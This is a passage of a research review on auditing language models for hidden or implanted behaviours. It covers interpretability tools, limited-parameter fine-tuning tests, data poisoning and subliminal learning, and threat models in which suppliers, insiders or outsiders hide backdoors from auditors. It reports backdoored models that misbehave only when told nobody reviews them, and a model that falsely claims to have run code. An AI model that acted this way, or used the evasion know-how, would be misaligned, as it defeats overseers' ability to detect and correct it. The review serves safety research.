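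The study also qualifies the advice to mix in unrelated data, which was an unreliable way to hide a behaviour, at least in models this small. With equal amounts of relevant and unrelated data, the activation oracle did clearly worse in two of eight comparisons, clearly better in two, and about the same in four. Mixing had similarly inconsistent effects among students, lowering accuracy by 17 points for those whose teachers were trained on demonstrations and raising it by 10 points for those whose teachers were trained on documents.

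Most successful identifications came from comparing the trained model with the one it started from. The tools generally did worse without a clean earlier version, which an auditor may not have. Sparse autoencoders produced so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. The variation in results was probably not due to chance in training, because changing the order of the training data made little difference, but the researchers checked this on only one behaviour.

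*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar dependence in models trained on medical questions. How well audits worked on a test model correlated with several measures of its realism. The paper recommends DPO, advises against mixing in chat data, and suggests merging the trained model's weights partway back towards the original. It does not establish that realism causes the difference, and the measures could stop being useful if researchers optimised for them too hard.

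### Behaviours that nobody planted

If narrow training leaves a mark that audit tools can detect, the tools may do worse on behaviours that arise without such training. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on mistakes and odd responses that models produced on prompts from real users. Nobody knows the true cause of such behaviour in advance, so they judged an explanation by whether it helped predict the effect of changing the prompt.

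In one case, a model called Gemma 3 misread a function that generates random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names "max" and "min" had evidently misled it, because the mistake occurred only once in 30 responses after an automated investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

The investigator ran five to 15 experiments like this for each behaviour, and the researchers turned the results into true and false claims. A claim counted as true if the change to the prompt altered the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it altered it by no more than 15. A second AI agent read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could also consult one of three white-box tools up to five times: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of an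 activation.

None of the tools improved the agent's predictions, and this held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. The researchers also had a more capable model spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not help.

The agent did take the tools' outputs into account. They sometimes improved its answer, for example by revealing that the model had memorised an association, but misleading outputs cancelled out these gains. The outputs usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour but almost never connected them. For changes that did affect the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly gave the cause for only 0.6% of claims.

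This task differed from an audit for an implanted behaviour because the agent already had a conversation in which the behaviour occurred, and much of what the tools reported added nothing to it. A vague clue could be more useful to an auditor who has not yet found any sign of a behaviour. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools for their success in earlier audits of models with implanted behaviours. The tools' failure here, together with the variation that Szablewski and colleagues found, makes it likely that some of that earlier success came from how researchers had implanted the behaviours.

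### Fine-tuning as a test

Auditors can also look for a behaviour by checking how readily a model learns it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while updating only a small, random share of its trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should need less change to show it openly.

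They measure this with the ratio

$$R = \frac{e(M_p)}{e(M_1)},$$

where $e$ is a score for how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts, $M_p$ is the model after training a share $p$ of the parameters, and $M_1$ is the model after training all of them. If a model scores 6 with 5% of the parameters and 8 with all of them, $R$ is 0.75. The auditor compares this with the same measurement on another model, or with other behaviours in the same model.

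In the first experiments, Kane and colleagues gave five models real backdoors, training them to misbehave only when the system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation, indicated that nobody would review the responses. One model, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten established prompting methods for drawing out hidden behaviour could not distinguish these models from clean ones. Training 5% of the parameters on examples without the trigger could distinguish them for all five behaviours.

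The method also worked on seven models from the AuditBench suite, built on Qwen3-14B, a smaller base model. All seven had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger anti-confession training, the combination on which the AuditBench agent did worst. Kane and colleagues used examples related to each hidden behaviour but not exactly matching it. However, they had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly, so the test was easier than one on the whole suite would have been.

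Naturally occurring behaviours gave a similar result. The model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not, but only a large search had found prompts that triggered this. With 5% of the parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was zero for both lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, which the search had never found.

The auditor has to choose the share of parameters carefully, because no model learns anything with too few and every model learns the behaviour with too many. The useful range differed between models, from about 3% to 25%. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

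With limited-parameter fine-tuning, an auditor does not need to know the trigger but still has to suspect roughly the right behaviour. That would be easy in malware detection, where the behaviour to worry about is always that the classifier accepts a malicious file. A language model could be hiding almost anything, so the auditor would need to prepare examples for many possible behaviours. An attacker who expected this test would also try to make the hidden behaviour slow to relearn, and no one had trained the models in these experiments to do that.

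## Which steps of the inference to large models hold

Nobody had designed the models in the auditing experiments to defeat a white-box tool. The argument that someone could do so relies on an analogy between language models and malware classifiers. The analogy holds only if the implanter can run the auditor's tools and those tools identify something the implanter can change. Harmless-looking data must also be able to implant a behaviour, and there must be some standard of a normal model that the altered one can be made to resemble.

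The evidence about harmless-looking data is fairly strong. An implanter's access depends on who they are, and the people with the best access have the least need for clean-label poisoning. The other two comparisons are weak because a language model's internal features form during training and nobody has a large stock of normal language models to imitate.

### Who could run the auditor's tools

The 2021 attacker could use a surrogate instead of the victim's classifier, because every classifier trained on EMBER receives the same features. White-box tools for language models depend much more on the particular model. A sparse autoencoder, for example, learns its features from one network's activations, and the same activation values can mean something else in another network. Someone who implants a behaviour and wants to know what the auditor will see therefore needs the audited model or a closely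 related one.

| Implanter | What they control | What they can run the auditor's tools on |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider who poisons data | Some of the training documents or examples | Public models, but usually not the model that learns from the data |
| Supplier of weights | The whole model until they hand it over | The audited model, with any tool they can obtain |
| Insider at the developer | Part of the training, and possibly part of the audit | The audited model, including with the developer's private tools |

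The outsider is closest to the 2021 attacker. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) covers outsiders who alter public web pages that developers collect for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. It also covers contractors who write examples for fine-tuning, though researchers have studied the feasibility of that route less. Either way, the outsider commits to the poisoned data before the finished model exists. Souly and colleagues point out that the defender can then inspect both the data and the model, and adapt the inspection to what the attacker has done.

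A supplier of weights, such as someone who publishes a fine-tuned version of an open model, has far more control. Readability varied enough between the training recipes Szablewski and colleagues tried that the supplier would have a real choice of which version to release. Researchers have also trained models against a particular monitor, and some of those models evaded it. However, the auditor receives a fixed copy of the weights and can examine it with tools the supplier never tried, including ones invented later.

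An insider may also know which private tools the auditors use. A developer can limit this advantage by keeping some tools away from the people who train the model.

These differences weaken the parallel with the 2021 attack. The malware attacker submitted only harmless files but could still run the explanation tool on a good substitute for the victim's classifier. With large models, an outsider also has to make the poisoned data look harmless, but can rarely test the resulting model. Suppliers and insiders can test the model, but they control its training and so don't need correct labels or ordinary-looking examples. The closest match among language models is an outsider who poisons data for a company fine-tuning an open model, because the outsider can download the same model and experiment on it.

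### What the attacker can change

Malware features have names and fixed positions. If SHAP values show that a certain linker version pushes the classifier towards the benign class, the attacker can write that version number into a file. After poisoning, the feature still records the linker version, even if its attribution has changed.

The words of a prompt are the nearest equivalent in a language model, and researchers have already applied an explanation-guided attack to them. Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2025) present Sensitron in *Trigger Where It Hurts*. It uses SHAP-style attributions to help design text triggers. They tested it on four small models that classify or summarise text: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5. In their main comparison of triggers, the attack succeeded 97.8% of the time and evaded three defences between 76% and 82% of the time.

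The attributions may have contributed only modestly to this. In the same comparison, triggers written by a language model without the attribution step succeeded 96.2% of the time and evaded the defences 67% to 74% of the time. Sensitron also pairs the poisoned examples with the attacker's chosen output, so unlike the 2021 attack, it is not a clean-label attack.

None of the three defences involved an auditor reading explanations. One looks for out-of-place words, another disturbs the input, and the last tries to reconstruct the trigger. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which triggers often received high attribution scores, which would help such an auditor.

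Triggers designed on BERT succeeded 82.3% of the time on RoBERTa and 78.5% on GPT-2, which supports the use of surrogates. But these rates measure only whether the attack still works on another model, and a trigger could keep its effect there while being easier to detect than on BERT.

Internal features are much harder to control than words. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explains that a language model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to many unrelated ones. Sparse autoencoders can separate some of these concepts. Anthropic used them to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would mean it had found at most about 3% of them.

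The tool does not list all of a model's features, which makes it hard for an implanter to predict which ones new training data will change. But the tool might also miss a behaviour that depends on unlisted features, even if the implanter makes no effort to hide it.

Training also changes a language model's internal features, so a map of its activations made before fine-tuning may not be accurate afterwards. The 2021 attacker, by contrast, could compute SHAP values once, on a clean classifier, because the list of features stayed the same.

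Even so, the original model can help predict some effects of fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines cases where training a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on other subjects too. In all twelve settings tested, bad behaviour was less common on prompts whose activations in the original model were further from those of the training data. Someone with the original model could therefore estimate before training where the bad behaviour would spread. This resembles computing SHAP values on a clean classifier, except that the estimate concerns the model's answers, not what an auditor's tool would show.

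*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that such estimates would be reliable. In its experiments, seemingly minor properties of the training data strongly affected this kind of misalignment. A few good examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately, but largely because the responses differed in length. Once the researchers corrected for length, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

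An implanter who can retrain the model many times can use trial and error instead of relying on accurate predictions. This again favours suppliers and insiders over outsiders, who may get only one attempt.

### Whether harmless-looking data can carry a behaviour

Clean-label poisoning relies on the classifier applying to malware what it learned from harmless files. For language models, the question is whether training data can produce an unwanted behaviour without containing examples of it.

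The best-known result on poisoning at scale shows how little poison an outsider may need, though it does not answer this question. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

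The small number is similar to that in Tian and colleagues' attack on EMBER, which needed only 30 files. However, the poisoned documents looked nothing like clean-label examples. They openly contained the trigger and the gibberish, so a person who read one would probably notice. They would be hard to find mainly because there was so much other text.

If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, about 1,680 tokens each, the largest model's training text would contain about 155 million documents. A filter that caught all 250 poisoned documents but also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones would return about 155,000 documents, of which fewer than two in 1,000 would be poisoned.

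The experiments used simple behaviours, and a more complicated one might need more data. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch language. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) came closer to clean-label poisoning with an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists contained nothing about animals. Each continuation was reasonable, so checking it against its prompt would reveal no mistake.

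The effect also differs from clean-label poisoning. A malware trigger is present in every poisoned file, so MDR could find the combination of values the files shared. The number lists have no comparable part that a person could identify. In the original experiments, the student's preference did not need a trigger either.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether number lists could pass on a backdoor. Their teacher models answered in French on 95.5% of prompts that included a female name. After training on lists with no names and no French, the student models answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. For female names, the rate for individual students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%.

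An outsider who can only submit text would find this harder. In the main experiment, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which contain more information than the finished lists. When Dubiński and colleagues used only the lists, they needed 4.5 million instead of 90,000. The student's rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%.

The outsider also needs a suitable teacher model, because Cloud and colleagues found that the effect did not occur between models with different origins. Dubiński and colleagues found the same when they tried to pass on a letter-counting skill. A student from another model family scored 9.5% on the task, compared with 9.3% for a student whose teacher lacked the skill. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer between different models is possible when the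 training questions cover a broad range of subjects. It also describes a method that selects suitable examples from existing data instead of having a teacher write new ones. This method is especially close to clean-label poisoning because the examples can all be genuine.

There is some dispute about how much these results matter outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. In one test, a model gave wolves as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but 12.9% with no system prompt. Before training, the figure was 8.9%. The result also depended on the size of the add-on, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

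Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a similar effect when they trained all of a model's weights, although it usually faded as training continued. LoRA is therefore not necessary, but Nief and colleagues seem right that the effect is fragile. An outsider who cannot choose the training settings would have little control over whether it occurs.

Other work uses training data that is easy to understand but has unexpected effects. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with obsolete names from an 1838 book. The model then took on a 19th-century persona when discussing other subjects. In another experiment, they combined 90 poisoned examples with 3,000 harmless ones that the model had written itself, which produced a persona that appeared only with a trigger. Training on the 90 examples alone produced the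 persona with or without the trigger.

These backdoors resemble the malware attack because the model extends a pattern to cases absent from the data. But the malware attacker has a narrower aim, which is to make a classifier with only two answers give one of them to a different kind of file. With a language model, the person choosing the data has to anticipate which of many possible personalities or habits the model will infer. Betley and colleagues also found a much weaker effect in open models than in GPT-4.1.

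Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can be necessary for such a backdoor. They added the name Michael as a trigger to 600 requests with outdated bird names. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, showed the 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its responses to prompts containing that name. Adding 20,000 requests with other users' names and modern bird names raised this to 71.9%, while the persona remained rare for other users.

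Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone do not show whether the persona goes with the name or with the task of naming birds. Clean examples of the same task show that it does not go with the task, so the model learns to associate it with the name. The same ambiguity arises in clean-label attacks. Turner and colleagues reduced it by distorting the rest of the image, and Utomo and colleagues did so by poisoning malware-like files.

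A developer who checks training data in batches might therefore train a test model on a suspicious batch, find almost no effect, and approve the batch for a larger dataset in which it creates a backdoor. But clean data does not always help the attacker. Clarke and colleagues note that an earlier study nearly eliminated subliminal learning by having a normal teacher supply a quarter of the data. In their own experiments, which tested only small models, unrelated instructions usually did little or nothing to strengthen the effect.

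The table compares the poisoned examples in these experiments with those in the 2021 attack.

| Experiment | Does each example look correct? | Does it contain a trigger? | Does it show the unwanted behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 attack on malware classifiers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud and colleagues, owls | Yes | No | No |
| Clarke and colleagues, bird names | Yes, though the names are outdated | Yes | No |

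The experiments with owls and bird names make it plausible that someone could implant a behaviour using training data that passes inspection by a person or program. They did not test whether the trained model would then pass a white-box audit. Harmless-looking data can still change a model in obvious ways, particularly if the auditor has something to compare the model with.

### What to compare a language model with

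In the malware experiments, the attacker and the defender both had plenty of benign files to compare against, and a defender using MNTD could train thousands of clean classifiers. Nobody can afford to train thousands of clean copies of a large language model, so an auditor needs something else to compare the model against.

The most useful candidate is the base model that the developer or supplier fine-tuned. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that a person cannot see the relevant patterns in the number lists, but comparing a model's activations before and after training on them can reveal the implanted behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify such a trait from the change in the model's weights, without the training data. The method uses the base model to work out which directions correspond to which words.

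In these cases, inspection flagged the model but not the data. The same happened in the malware attack, where MNTD detected the greedy backdoor that Isolation Forest had missed.

Both methods had favourable conditions, however, because the student models had learned from little besides the number lists. A commercial model goes through many kinds of fine-tuning after pretraining, and most of the differences from its base model are intentional. An auditor with a clean earlier version would still have to pick out one unwanted change among them, and that change might not stand out.

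If the poison entered during pretraining, the base model contains the backdoor too, and the auditor has to go back to an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Souly and colleagues scattered the 250 poisoned documents evenly through pretraining. A checkpoint saved 40% of the way through would have been trained on about 100 of them, which might be too few to create the backdoor. But it would also lack 60% of the ordinary training, and the resulting differences would probably obscure those caused by the backdoor.

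An auditor can also compare a model with itself by changing the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changes. Karvonen and colleagues automated this for unexpected behaviours, at roughly $1–2 per investigation. The method requires no clean model and no interpretation of activations. But the auditor must first see the behaviour, so the method is little use against a backdoor whose trigger nobody has found.

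The lack of a good reference also makes the implanter's job harder. The greedy method chooses values that are common in benign files, but no equivalent count exists for normal activations. A supplier could instead try to keep the altered model close to its base model. That might defeat one comparison, but the auditor could choose a different checkpoint, set of prompts or measure of distance after receiving the weights.

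### Dependable check or one layer among several

Researchers disagree about how much an audit could eventually achieve. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei compares the goal of interpretability to an MRI scan, a check-up that would probably identify a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He thought the field would very likely reach this point within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

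He was optimistic partly because of recent progress in finding features and tracing how they combine to produce an answer, and partly because human auditors had found a planted flaw. His broader reason was that a model's answers are poor evidence of whether it is deceptive, since a deceptive model would give whatever answers made it look trustworthy. A method that examines the model's internal calculation does not have to rely on those answers.

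Amodei adds the condition that interpretability should serve as a test set, an independent check that plays no part in training. He argues that developers should be very hesitant to train a production model on the outputs of interpretability tools, because the model could then learn to produce good readings without having good aims. Even using the readings repeatedly to decide what to change in training would gradually weaken the check.

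Amodei worried that honest developers might spoil their own test. A supplier or insider who wanted to hide a behaviour could spoil it deliberately. The test would then be reliable only if the auditor had tools or comparisons that the implanter could not use in advance. An outsider who poisons data is less of a threat to the test in this way, since outsiders seldom have access to the model.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) writes that he no longer believes interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, though he once thought it was the only one. He agrees that behavioural tests have deep flaws but argues that people apply a double standard when they overlook similar flaws in interpretability. Its tools make errors, and models pack many concepts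 into the same neurons. These problems would prevent very confident conclusions even if no model could deliberately disguise its internal activity.

Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doubts that any current approach will achieve this for systems far more intelligent than people. He recommends combining imperfect methods, including reading a model's written reasoning, setting traps for it and questioning several copies separately. He is not certain of his forecast, because large numbers of AI researchers might produce breakthroughs he cannot foresee. He also corrected an early version of the essay to acknowledge that Amodei had not explicitly called interpretability the only reliable path.

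By the end of 2025, Nanda's team had changed its research to match this view. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described a move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards work that researchers can test on current ones. He drew on Anthropic's research into evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which are simple classifiers for detecting one chosen thing in a model's activations.

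Anthropic's practice in 2026 also seems closer to a mix of methods than a single scan. White-box analyses were only a small part of its alignment assessment of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. With 2027 weeks away, neither the published audits nor the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, show that interpretability can reliably detect most problems. Amodei's longer forecast extends to between 2030 and 2035, so these results don't establish whether it is right.

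Combining audit methods helps only if they miss different behaviours. Suppose a white-box tool and a set of behavioural tests each miss 30% of implanted behaviours. Together they miss 9% if their misses are independent, but still 30% if they both miss the same behaviours.

AuditBench gives some reason to worry about this, because its agent relied on conversation to confirm findings from white-box tools, so the two kinds of evidence were not fully separate. A better portfolio of methods would let each one raise an alarm without confirmation from the others, though it would also produce more false alarms.
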